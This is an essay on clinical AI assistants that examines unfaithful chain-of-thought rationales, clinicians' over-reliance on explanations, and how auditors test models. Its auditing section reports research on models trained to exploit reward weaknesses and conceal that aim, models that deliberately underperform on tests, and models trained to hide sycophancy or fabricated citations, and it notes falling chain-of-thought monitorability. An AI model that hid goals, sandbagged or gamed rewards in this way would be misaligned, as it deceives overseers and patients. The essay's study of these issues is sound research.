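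The faulty questions show where such checking can fail. Fourteen of them lacked a figure needed for the correct answer, and twelve were ambiguous. Neither o1 nor OpenAI's o3-mini pointed out any of these problems, and the later GPT-5.2 Pro identified six. If neither the question nor the answer mentions a chest scan, a clinician who reads a confident argument about a patient's heartburn has no reason to look for one.

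### Problems that require written reasoning

Another reply is that a chain of thought should be harder to fake when the model can't solve the problem without it, because the model then has to use the text as working notes. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* describes research in which answers depended more on the written chain for problems that needed more computation and for models trained specifically for reasoning.

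The reply is reasonable, but it gives the least assurance for simple questions, such as choosing a dose of apixaban, which takes three comparisons. It may apply better to a patient with twelve interacting drugs. In Xu and colleagues' study, the models did about as well without a chain of thought, so those exam questions apparently did not require one.

The newest models also need written reasoning for fewer problems. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra can do many more tasks without a chain of thought, and described "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models" (quoted in Davies and Bearman, 2026, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*). Monitorability is how well someone can detect harmful behaviour by reading the chain of thought, and it depends partly on faithfulness. Google says Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than earlier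 Gemini models, though its reasoning is still legible and informative. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models.

Davies and Bearman recommend that developers publish five measurements, including scores from a set of faithfulness tests. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published some but not all of them. Outsiders can't reproduce the scores without the model's raw chains of thought, and a hospital whose product shows only a summary of the reasoning can't run the tests.

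### How well people explain their own choices

Clinicians also give reasons that did not drive their decisions. The classic evidence comes from a psychology experiment in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), in which shoppers judged four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but no one spontaneously gave its position as a reason. This is close to a planted-cue test with people in place of models.

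The comparison with doctors is a fair objection to rejecting language models merely because their stated reasons can be unfaithful, but it doesn't make those reasons more useful as evidence. When hospitals investigate a serious error, they look at charts, test results and what colleagues saw rather than relying on the doctor's own account.

A hospital can send a model the same case hundreds of times, with and without a remark about 2.5 mg, whereas a doctor can't forget a patient and decide again with one fact changed. The hospital can therefore measure hidden influences on the model that would be very hard to measure in one doctor. It also has more reason to measure them, because every clinician who uses the model may encounter them.

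### What would settle the matter

Faithfulness matters most to a hospital or investigator who wants to find the cause of an error and predict which other patients it will affect.

Some researchers test that predictive value directly. A person or another model sees a question and the original model's answer, and predicts how that model will answer altered versions of the question. The researchers repeat the test with the model's explanation added:

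gain = accuracy of predictions with the explanation − accuracy without it

For example, a reviewer might correctly predict 60% of an assistant's doses for altered patient cases without seeing its rationale and 80% after seeing it, a gain of 20 percentage points. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations did help to predict their behaviour. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) applies the same approach to human users as well as AI judges. Explanations can improve prediction despite the poor results on planted cues, because a rationale can reveal a model's usual rule and still omit the remark that changed one answer.

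A convincing clinical test would use the assistants that hospitals now buy, with realistic charts and open-ended questions. Researchers would plant influences that occur in practice, such as a clinician's guess, an old dose in a note or an outdated drug label. They would ask each question many times with and without the influence, and have clinicians judge whether the rationale identified the influence. They would also have reviewers use the rationales to predict what the assistant would advise when details of the patient's case were changed.

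If the influence changed the advice in 300 separate cases and the rationale identified it every time, the researchers could be 95% confident that the true omission rate in similar cases was below about 1%. A hospital could then reasonably start an investigation from the rationale. If the rationales omitted the influence in a quarter of the cases, the hospital would have to find causes by changing the inputs and rerunning the questions.

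## Do explanations help clinicians reject wrong recommendations?

The clinician treating the 82-year-old needs to know that 2.5 mg is the wrong dose, not what caused the model's error. An explanation helps if clinicians who see it reject more wrong advice and still accept good advice. Whether they like the explanation or trust the system more because of it is a separate question. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes trust as a willingness to give the benefit of the doubt, and reliance as a willingness or intention to depend on a system. A clinician may distrust an assistant and still prescribe most of the doses it suggests.

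### Measuring over-reliance and under-reliance

Researchers can measure reliance directly if clinicians answer once alone and again after seeing the advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, use two rates that count only the cases in which advice could change the result. They report how often clinicians behave well, and subtracting those figures from 100% gives the two kinds of failure:

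under-reliance = (wrong first answers kept despite correct advice) / (all wrong first answers followed by correct advice)

over-reliance = (right first answers abandoned after wrong advice) / (all right first answers followed by wrong advice)

Suppose clinicians make 1,000 decisions about apixaban doses, and the assistant recommends the right dose in 900 of them. In 200 cases, the clinician's first answer is wrong and the assistant is right. In 80, the clinician's first answer is right and the assistant is wrong, and in 20 both are wrong. The table compares an assistant that gives only a dose with one that adds a persuasive rationale.

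| | Dose only | Dose with rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong first answers corrected | 100 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| Right first answers abandoned | 16 of 80 | 48 of 80 |
| Under-reliance | 50% | 20% |
| Over-reliance | 20% | 60% |
| Correct final answers | 864 of 1,000 | 892 of 1,000 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 64 of 100 | 32 of 100 |

Showing the rationale raises overall accuracy from 86.4% to 89.2%, but clinicians catch half as many of the assistant's errors. A hospital that looked only at overall accuracy would choose to show it. If an update then made the assistant worse and clinicians kept behaving the same way, showing the rationale would lower overall accuracy once the assistant was right less than about 83% of the time.

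### Heat maps that revealed a bias

The best-known experiment on this question used image-reading models. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, recruited clinicians at hospitals in 13 US states. Each clinician read nine short cases of acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause (HealthDay, 2023). Two cases came without AI, to establish baseline accuracy. Six came with a model's predictions, and the researchers randomly assigned some clinicians to also see explanations, which highlighted parts of the patient's X-ray.

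Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians' accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above the baseline when clinicians saw an ordinary model's predictions and explanations. Accuracy fell by 11.3 points when they saw predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, and adding explanations did not make up the loss.

According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations revealed the problem by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. An explanation can therefore be faithful to the model and still fail to protect the patient. A written explanation such as "this prediction depends on the patient's age" might have worked better than a highlighted patch of bone, but a language model influenced by age would not necessarily write one.

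### Trust went up, down or nowhere

Much of the early research measured clinicians' trust in AI rather than whether they caught its errors. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, 2024) reviewed ten studies from a search that ended in March 2023. Explanations increased trust in five studies and had no significant effect in three. In the other two, the effect depended on how clear and coherent the explanation was. All ten studies had at least a moderate risk of bias.

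One of the ten studies did include wrong advice. In it, 41 practitioners reviewed chemotherapy recommendations. They were more inclined to accept recommendations with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify the incorrect ones. In an earlier study by the same team, some physicians and pharmacists skipped the explanations, and others read them to confirm what they already thought.

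The review also includes evidence in favour of explanations, from 223 physicians who read chest X-rays. Those without specialist training in radiology made more accurate diagnoses when the advice came with marks on the image. Radiologists' accuracy didn't improve, and trust hardly changed in either group. Measuring trust is therefore a poor substitute for measuring decisions. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports that explanations made dermatologists more confident and more trusting, but a hospital can't infer from this that the dermatologists would catch more of the system's mistakes.

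### Planted errors in a chatbot's advice

Most experiments with language models have deliberately added errors to the advice and measured how much the errors worsened clinicians' decisions. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of AI training, diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

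About 70% of participants consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases where the advice was unaltered, the group given flawed advice scored about 28 points lower on the other cases.

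The trial shows that physicians make worse diagnoses with wrong advice than with right advice, but it had no group without AI. Part of the gap may therefore be because the group given wrong advice missed out on help, rather than because it gave up right answers. Discussing the trial in an October 2026 article, Ashoo writes that AI training made no difference to automation bias, but the trial can't show this because every participant had been trained. It does show that wrong advice could still mislead physicians after 20 hours of training.

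Ashoo also describes a September 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine* in which junior clinicians in simulated encounters looked for false statements in medical information written by GPT-4o. They detected 15.8% of the false statements, and 13% of the clinicians detected none. They did no better when the stakes were higher. Experienced doctors may detect more.

### What happens when researchers vary the rationale

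To find out what a rationale adds, researchers have to give some clinicians the advice with a rationale and others the advice alone. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with 101 US radiologists in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans. The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a plain answer, a ranked list of five diagnoses with comments on each, or step-by-step reasoning toward a single diagnosis.

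Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, 7.2 points more accurate than those given a plain answer and 9.7 points more accurate than those given the list. This is the strongest result so far in favour of written reasons. Spitzer and colleagues argue that accuracy rose because the reasoning helped radiologists judge whether GPT-4 was right, but their figures on how often radiologists followed the advice only partly support this explanation.

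| | Plain answer | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 65% for its first choice | 80% |
| Radiologists who followed a correct diagnosis | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Radiologists who followed a wrong diagnosis | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation was itself correct. Compared with the plain answer, step-by-step reasoning made radiologists more likely to accept good advice, but they followed wrong advice about as often. GPT-4 was also right in one more case out of 20 when it reasoned step by step. The advantage over the plain answer remained after the researchers adjusted for whether the advice was correct. When they adjusted instead for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics, the advantage was no longer statistically significant. Even the "plain" answers often included a brief reason, so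 the experiment mostly compared short rationales with long ones.

For the apixaban case, this suggests that a longer rationale would make a clinician more willing to accept a correct dose but do little to stop them accepting the incorrect 2.5 mg dose. The step-by-step text did not make wrong advice more persuasive, although many critics of explanations would have expected it to.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, found even less harm among doctors. They asked 153 primary care physicians to diagnose 12 photographs of skin conditions with help from an image-reading network that was right about 79% of the time. Some physicians saw only the network's diagnosis and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map, similar images, or an explanation written by GPT-4V. The physicians' first choice was right 11.5% of the time without help, and 21.5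 percentage points more often with it. Wrong advice hardly changed their accuracy, whichever explanation they saw.

This is less reassuring because the physicians' initial accuracy was so low. Bad advice can make a physician abandon a right answer only if the physician had one to begin with. The network was wrong on about 2.5 of each physician's 12 photographs. If the physicians' initial accuracy on those was also 11.5%, the 153 physicians would have had about 44 right answers to lose in total, divided among eight experimental groups. The study could therefore easily have missed a serious problem with over-reliance.

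The same paper also gives some support for written explanations, because physicians who saw them had confidence that tracked their accuracy better than that of physicians without AI (a correlation of 0.49 compared with 0.08). *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* similarly found that when the tool was wrong about genetic syndromes, users' confidence fell more if they saw explanations, though the estimates were too imprecise to be sure. Lower confidence in bad advice may at least prompt clinicians to check it, for example by looking up a dose.

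People with less training fared worse. Xu, Hu and colleagues also asked 623 members of the public to tell melanoma from harmless moles. Written explanations raised their accuracy by 13.4 points when the network was right and lowered it by 21.1 points when it was wrong. The diagnosis alone raised accuracy by 8.6 points when right and lowered it by 14.6 when wrong. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 111 medical students. Misleading explanations significantly lowered the students' diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones gave no significant improvement over no explanation.

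### Citations that seem to support the answer

Chanda and colleagues tested what clinicians do with the sources an assistant cites. They built CORA, an assistant that searches dermatology guidelines and textbooks and cites the passages it used. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw CORA's answer with its sources, rated whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own response.

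Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When CORA was right and the physician had been wrong, the physician switched in 110 of 171 cases, and when CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, the physician held firm in 31 of 48. That makes under-reliance and over-reliance each about 35%. These averages conceal a large difference according to how the physician had rated the sources:

| | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to |
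|---|---|---|
| Under-reliance | 28 of 121 (23%) | 33 of 50 (66%) |
| Over-reliance | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

Relying on a supporting source is usually reasonable. On questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them found a supporting source and 65.8% when they did not. The remaining errors are hard to catch because a passage can discuss the right disease or drug without establishing the answer. For example, an assistant might wrongly recommend 2.5 mg of apixaban and cite a passage from the label that mentions that dose, age 80 and kidney function. A clinician who checked only that the source was real and relevant would become more confident in the mistake.

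Such citations are apparently common. Ashoo cites a 2026 study of GPT-5 and two older OpenAI models in which evidence supported only 60% to 65% of the content of their medical assessments.

The finding about over-reliance is tentative because it is based on 23 decisions and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. Physicians rated the sources after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already doubted themselves may have been more inclined to see the sources as supporting it. No group saw CORA's answers without citations, so some of the improvement may also have come from thinking about the question twice.

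### Why the results differ

Expertise explains some of the disagreement. In Xu, Hu and colleagues' study, medical students deferred to the network more than physicians did on the same task. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* quotes Xu as explaining that experts can test a rationale against what they already know, while less experienced people may treat it as part of the evidence. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, wrong suggestions about ear infections did not mislead the most experienced physicians.

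However, even experienced clinicians can be misled. *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar) cites a study in which wrong AI suggestions misled radiologists reading mammograms at every level of experience. Rejecting a wrong recommendation probably depends on knowledge of the particular question. A cardiologist will see at once that one criterion isn't enough to halve the dose of apixaban, but may not know enough about rashes to spot a similar error. This is worrying because, as the OpenEvidence study found, clinicians often ask these tools about fields other than their own.

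Clinicians also need time to check an explanation, and most experiments give them plenty. Spitzer and colleagues set no upper time limit, and Chanda and colleagues required physicians to judge every source before answering, whereas a clinician on a ward can ignore the sources. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), the participants, mostly experienced specialists, took a median of 106 seconds per case, which is closer to the time a busy clinician has. In that time, a clinician can compare a creatinine of 1.2 with a threshold of 1.5 but can hardly read two conflicting trials.

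Xu, Hu and colleagues suspect that fluent wording is part of the problem. A heat map takes effort to interpret, whereas prose offers a complete story and can change what the reader sees. After reading about an "irregular border", a person may see one on a harmless mole. The researchers' instructions to GPT-4V may also have encouraged a confident tone. But fluency can't be the whole explanation, because in the radiology experiment the lists and the step-by-step explanations both ran to about 200 words, yet radiologists followed wrong advice at least twice as often when it came as a list than when it came with a step-by-step explanation.

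An explanation may help clinicians reject a wrong recommendation mainly when it contains a claim they can check against something the model didn't produce. For example, a clinician can check "Creatinine is raised and meets the criterion" against the chart and the drug label in seconds. "The lower dose is safer in frail patients" is less useful because it sounds reasonable whether or not it applies. Jabbour and colleagues' heat maps made no claim about the patient. This remains a hypothesis because no experiment has varied only whether the explanation contains a checkable claim, but it would explain why the same clinicians can benefit from one rationale and be misled by the next.

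### Designs that might work better

Supporters of explainability can reply that these experiments tested poor explanations and that better designs would succeed. One proposal is to have clinicians commit to an answer before they see the advice. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think about the evidence for themselves. Xu, Hu and colleagues recommend it because more physicians deferred completely to the network when its advice came first. With written explanations, the share who did so rose by 19 percentage points.

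That evidence is weak. Each of the eight groups had about 19 physicians, so a 19-point difference amounts to three or four people. The study also counted physicians as deferential if they were right only when the network was right, which would include anyone who didn't recognise the conditions in the other photographs. The order made no difference to final accuracy.

All the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study also answered first, but they still gave up 15 of 23 right answers when a source seemed to support the wrong one. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which early suggestions improved diagnosis, but suggestions made after doctors had formed a hypothesis helped very little. Answering first may therefore reduce over-reliance by increasing under-reliance. It does at least give the hospital a record of what the clinician thought before seeing the advice.

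A second proposal is to present evidence for and against each option. The radiology experiment tested something close to this, a list of five diagnoses with reasons why each did or did not fit, and the list did badly. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages people from thinking of a sixth. GPT-4 also made different mistakes in each format, so the cases it got wrong in the list may have been harder for radiologists anyway. None of these experiments tested a simpler version, in which the assistant gives the best argument against its own recommendation. For apixaban, that might be "the label requires two criteria, so check the weight and creatinine".

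The best evidence for a new design comes from a study of warnings that did not depend on the model's own reasons. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and a score supplied by three language models from other families. Physicians who saw these warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

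Both groups received the same flawed advice, so the warnings probably caused the improvement. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from rejecting errors and how much from making better use of correct advice. Planted errors may also be unusually easy for other models to spot. If several models had learned the same mistaken rule about patients over 80, the traffic light would be green for the wrong dose, giving the clinician another reason to accept it.

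*Beyond AI advice* (2026) goes further and argues against showing clinicians the advice at all. The software instead combines the clinician's independent judgment with the AI's, which the paper reports is more accurate. In the invented example of 1,000 apixaban decisions, the clinician and the assistant would disagree in 280 cases, each of which would need an extra check. If a pharmacist resolved all of these correctly, the final dose would be wrong only in the 20 cases where both were wrong, compared with 108 cases when clinicians saw the advice with its rationale. This arrangement suits a choice between two doses better than an open question, where the clinician consults the model because they have no answer of their own.

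### A trial that would settle the question

Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that separately varies whether a recommendation is correct and how good the evidence for it is. Correct and incorrect recommendations would each appear with a source that supports the recommendation, one that only matches its topic, one that contradicts it, or no source. Researchers could extend this to rationales by adding a group that sees only the recommendation, a group that also sees reasons with checkable claims about the patient, and a group that sees equally fluent reasons without such claims.

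A trial of this question should also use real mistakes made by assistants that hospitals now use, and show every group the same ones. The mistakes should be fairly rare, because clinicians who see an error in every second case, as in the trials with planted errors, may become more suspicious than they would be at work. Participants should have a minute or two per case, and some cases should fall outside their specialty. A separate group working without AI would show how many clinicians would have been right on their own.

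The main result should be the share of wrong recommendations that clinicians reject, reported next to the share of correct ones they accept. Researchers would need about 150 decisions on wrong recommendations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in rejections from 60% to 75%. If one recommendation in ten is wrong, that means 1,500 decisions per group, or 75 clinicians judging 20 cases each. The number needed would be somewhat higher because decisions by the same clinician tend to be similar.

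Questions of judgment would need a different standard. In the sepsis experiment, physicians chose an average of 7.7 different treatments for each case, from 14 to 16 options, so marking one as correct would be arbitrary. A panel could instead identify the clearly unsafe options, and researchers could count how often clinicians chose them.

Hospitals would have grounds to require checkable reasons if clinicians who saw them rejected more wrong advice than clinicians who didn't, and accepted as much good advice. If the reasons only made clinicians accept more advice, right or wrong, a hospital would do better to spend its money on a more accurate assistant and on having someone other than the prescriber check the doses.

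## What can an audit find, and how much access does it need?

If prescribers miss many wrong doses, a hospital needs someone else to look for them. An independent auditor can test the whole system, for instance by checking its apixaban doses against the drug's label. Some researchers think auditors need only black-box access, which lets them send the system inputs and see its outputs. Others think they also need white-box access, which lets them inspect the model's weights and internal activity. The evidence comes from both prediction models, which calculate a risk from a fixed set of data about a patient, and clinical assistants built on language models, which give advice in response to almost any text.

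### Replaying real cases

The simplest way to audit a system is to send it past cases and compare its advice with a guideline or a specialist panel's judgment. This shows how the system handles the patients a hospital sees, and it can reveal a bias that no single answer would show. *Authors' Response to Peer Reviews*, which concerns a retrospective study of treatment decisions, reports that language models were biased toward replacing heart valves through a catheter. The treatment each patient originally received is a poor standard for comparison, because the doctor may also have been wrong.

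Rare errors require many cases. If an error occurs in a fraction p of cases, the chance that n independent cases include none is (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the auditor needs:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

An error that affects one case in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 cases to find. The sample of 298 conversations in the Saint-Luc example would have a 26% chance of including such an error. The formula also assumes that the reviewer recognises every error. A reviewer who misses half needs about 6/p cases. Asking about one patient 3,000 times doesn't help, because it shows only how the advice for that patient varies.

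An auditor who chooses which cases to test needs far fewer than one who samples at random. Suppose a dosing assistant makes mistakes only with patients who meet the age criterion for apixaban but no other criterion. These patients make up 2% of cases, and the assistant gets 5% of their doses wrong, so its overall error rate is one in 1,000. To be fairly sure of seeing at least one error, the auditor would need about 3,000 random cases but only about 60 from this group. But the auditor has to know which group to test, and much of the dispute about access is over how auditors can find that out.

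### Changing one detail about the patient

An auditor can also change one detail that should not matter, such as race, hold the rest of the case fixed, and compare the model's two answers. The auditor doesn't need to know the correct answer for every case, because the evidence is the difference between the two answers.

Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024), in *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, gave nine language models 500 emergency cases. Each case came in one version without social details and 23 versions that added an identity, such as race, income level or sexual orientation. The models answered questions about urgency, tests, treatment and mental health assessment. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the team later expanded the audit to 1,000 cases, 32 identities and more than 1.7 million answers.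 Models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients labelled as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often as for other patients. They also recommended advanced imaging more often for patients with high incomes. Neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported the differences.

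Newer models did not necessarily do better. In *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 showed no improvement over GPT-4o and seemed worse on several measures. *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* found a similar pattern in ten models. The odds that a model would recommend a mental health assessment were 1.63 times as high for Black unhoused patients as for the control group. If 20% of control patients received that recommendation, about 29% of Black unhoused patients would.

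A November 2026 audit of pain treatment found much less. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested 17 models in 24 configurations and collected 58,080 responses. They varied the patient's race and sex, which they either stated or suggested through a name. None of the 1,386 comparisons with a White man remained statistically significant after a study-wide correction for multiple comparisons. Six were significant under a more lenient correction within each configuration, and in all six the model rated a Black patient's pain higher or offered a Black patient an opioid more often.

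These results conflict less than they seem to. Young and Matthews did not vary housing, income or sexual orientation, which produced some of the largest differences in the other audits. Their results are also less certain for opioids than for pain ratings. The first part of their study, with four models and six cases, could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often models recommended strong opioids.

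Their audit also shows that, with this design, an auditor who skips the repeat test could mistake ordinary sampling variation for bias. One model, Ministral 3, changed its decision about a strong opioid in 16.0% of pairs when they repeated the same question with a new random seed. Also changing the patient's identity through the name raised this only to 18.9%.

The names an audit uses also affect what it finds. "Greg Baker" and "Todd Walsh" both stood for White men, but Google's Gemma 3 rated the pain of patients with other identities an average of 0.13 points higher than Baker's and only 0.01 points higher than Walsh's. In a pilot, the researchers included the patient's own pain rating, and two of the four models copied it every time, so those answers could not have shown any bias in the models' own assessment of pain.

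The largest differences were between configurations. For the same White male patients, the share of responses recommending the high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93%. A hospital therefore has to audit the configuration it uses, including its system prompt. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026), for example, used a prompt with an instruction to ignore race, insurance and housing, so its results might not hold for a product without that instruction.

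A hospital also cannot infer fairness from accuracy. *Beyond Accuracy* treats answering correctly and giving stable answers when race and sex are changed as separate properties, each of which needs its own test. Rao, Boutrous and colleagues (2026) note in *Exploring Bias in Medical Applications of Large Language Models* that no unified framework exists for applying such tests to medical language models.

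### Planting flaws to test the auditor

When an audit of a real product finds nothing, the product may be sound or the audit may be weak. Researchers can tell these apart by planting flaws and checking whether auditors find them.

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, ran a blinded test of this kind. The language model GPT-6 Astra was the auditor, and the systems it audited were prediction models that gave no advice. The researchers trained eight of these on data from a large stroke trial. Each used 25 facts about a patient to predict either death, or death or dependency, within six months. They then made three flawed copies of each by adding an error δ to the model's output:

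f′(x) = f(x) + δ(x)

Here f(x) is the predicted risk in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), for a patient with characteristics x. The researchers planted three kinds of flaw:

- Under-prediction: δ was −1 for a particular group, such as older patients with a certain symptom. This turns a predicted risk of 20% into about 8%.
- Reversal: an established risk factor lowered the predicted risk instead of raising it.
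- Implausible step: the predicted risk jumped or dropped by one unit at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or number of hours since the stroke.

GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times. It could run calculations and request predictions for patients it made up, but it could not see the models' workings. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits (96%; 95% confidence interval 80% to 99%). All three failures were on the same model, which had the smallest reversal. A typical audit took 16 minutes.

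The auditor also raised many false or trivial alarms. Of the 1,089 reported problems that the researchers could check, 60% failed a test they had set in advance. For steps and subgroups, the test required an effect of at least 0.25 log-odds. Most of the failed reports described something real but small, but 15% of the 1,089 described something the researchers could not find in the model.

GPT-6 Astra nearly always listed the planted flaw first when a model had one. But it also reported problems in 21 of 24 audits of models with no planted flaw, and the first problem listed passed the check in only six of them. A hospital that doesn't know whether its model is flawed can't assume the first item is serious, so someone has to check each report with further queries.

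A conventional program written for the task found all 24 flaws. Its developers knew what kinds of flaw to look for and gave it a list of established risk factors. GPT-6 Astra had no such list, but its instructions named the three kinds of flaw, so the test does not show how well GPT-6 Astra would find an unexpected kind.

A companion study, *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026), compared access levels using small networks trained on simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. One network's training records omitted many deaths among women farmers over 65, as might happen when families take dying patients home. GPT-6 Astra identified this group in all three audits with the weights and all three without them. It also found relationships planted in other networks equally well with or without the weights, provided it could run calculations. Repairing the biased network did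 require the weights, but a simple program repaired it slightly better than GPT-6 Astra did.

This is good evidence that outside testing can work for small prediction models. The largest network had 38,401 weights, while Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters, about 26 million times as many. The stroke models took 25 numbers as input and always gave the same output for the same patient, so an auditor could test thousands of combinations with little computing. A model that gives advice accepts any text and may answer the same question differently each time.

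### Hidden behaviour in language models

Researchers have also planted flaws in general-purpose language models. In Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), four teams with different levels of access examined a model trained to exploit weaknesses in how training scores answers, and to conceal this aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams discovered the aim. With only four teams, the effect of access is hard to separate from the teams' skill. *AuditBench* also cites a 2025 experiment in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. A clinical auditor would miss such a fault if the model hid it during the audit.

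AuditBench repeats the exercise on a larger scale, with 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each version has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as agreeing with users who are wrong or making up citations. The researchers also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses.

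With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. That tool had another model write many openings, which the audited model then continued as plain text outside the chat format. This is still black-box access, but a hospital with only a chat window could not use the tool.

Tools that examined the model's internal activity sometimes helped, but did worse than the best black-box tools. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite internal activity as labelled features, gave little benefit on average. For one version biased against AI regulation, they raised successes from 1 to 8 out of 16, but two black-box tools each reached 15. In the versions hardest to audit, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

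These results weaken the claim that seeing inside a model automatically improves an audit. They don't show that outside testing is sufficient, since even the best tool failed in 42% of attempts. The investigator was also a fairly small model, and a more capable one might make better use of internal evidence.

### Finding leaked information in clinical notes

Auditors can also examine what a model relies on. In *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026) trained BioClinicalBERT, a small language model that reads notes, to predict whether a patient would go home the day after spine surgery. Used this way, it was a prediction model and gave no advice.

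The data covered 1,956 hospital stays, of which 438 ended the day after surgery. The researchers removed later notes that might reveal the outcome, but notes from the day of surgery could still include phrases such as "anticipate discharge tomorrow". A model that relies on such phrases bases its prediction on the staff's plan rather than on the patient's readiness to leave.

They used SHAP, which estimates how much each word affects a prediction, and found that words such as "discharge" and "dc" had a strong influence. They then masked influential discharge-related words in the training notes and trained the model again:

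| | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| Next-day discharges that the model identified | 68% | 57% |
| Predicted discharges that were correct | 61% | 66% |
| Chance of ranking a next-day discharge above a longer stay | 88% | 85% |
| Average squared error of the predicted probabilities (lower is better) | 0.093 | 0.071 |

The retrained model identified fewer discharges, but its probabilities were more accurate. The researchers did not mask random words for comparison, so some of the change may not be due to the particular words they chose. They also acknowledge that some of the masked words may reflect legitimate clinical planning.

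This audit needed less access than the word "interpretability" suggests. SHAP uses the model's predicted probabilities, so an outsider who could obtain them could run that step without the weights. The researchers masked only words they had listed in advance, so the method confirmed a suspicion but would not have removed an unexpected clue. Mu and Chen's work on formatting artefacts is a better example of inspecting internal features, because they searched the model's internal activity without a list of suspect words.

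### The argument that auditors need to see inside

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that a system has too many possible inputs for outside testing to give a general understanding of it. Auditors have to guess which inputs matter, so their results depend on their guesses. A developer who knows the test cases can also correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. For example, a vendor might fix an assistant's answers to an auditor's apixaban questions, but the assistant might still confuse the criteria when the questions are worded differently.

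Auditors limited to outside testing also have difficulty locating a fault in a product with several parts, such as a search program, a language model and a filter. With white-box access, they can examine each part separately. They can also calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, and use this to search for failures more efficiently. For language models, such searches often produce text that looks like nonsense to people, so the searches are more useful for finding ways to attack a system than for finding the mistakes a clinician would meet on a ward.

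Casper and colleagues also hope that internal evidence can help rule out a fault. For example, if nothing in a model's internal activity distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones, the model probably doesn't adapt its answers to a user's politics. This approach would rarely work for a patient's sex or age, because a clinical model needs to represent them for legitimate reasons. The auditor would have to show how the model uses that information, which is much harder.

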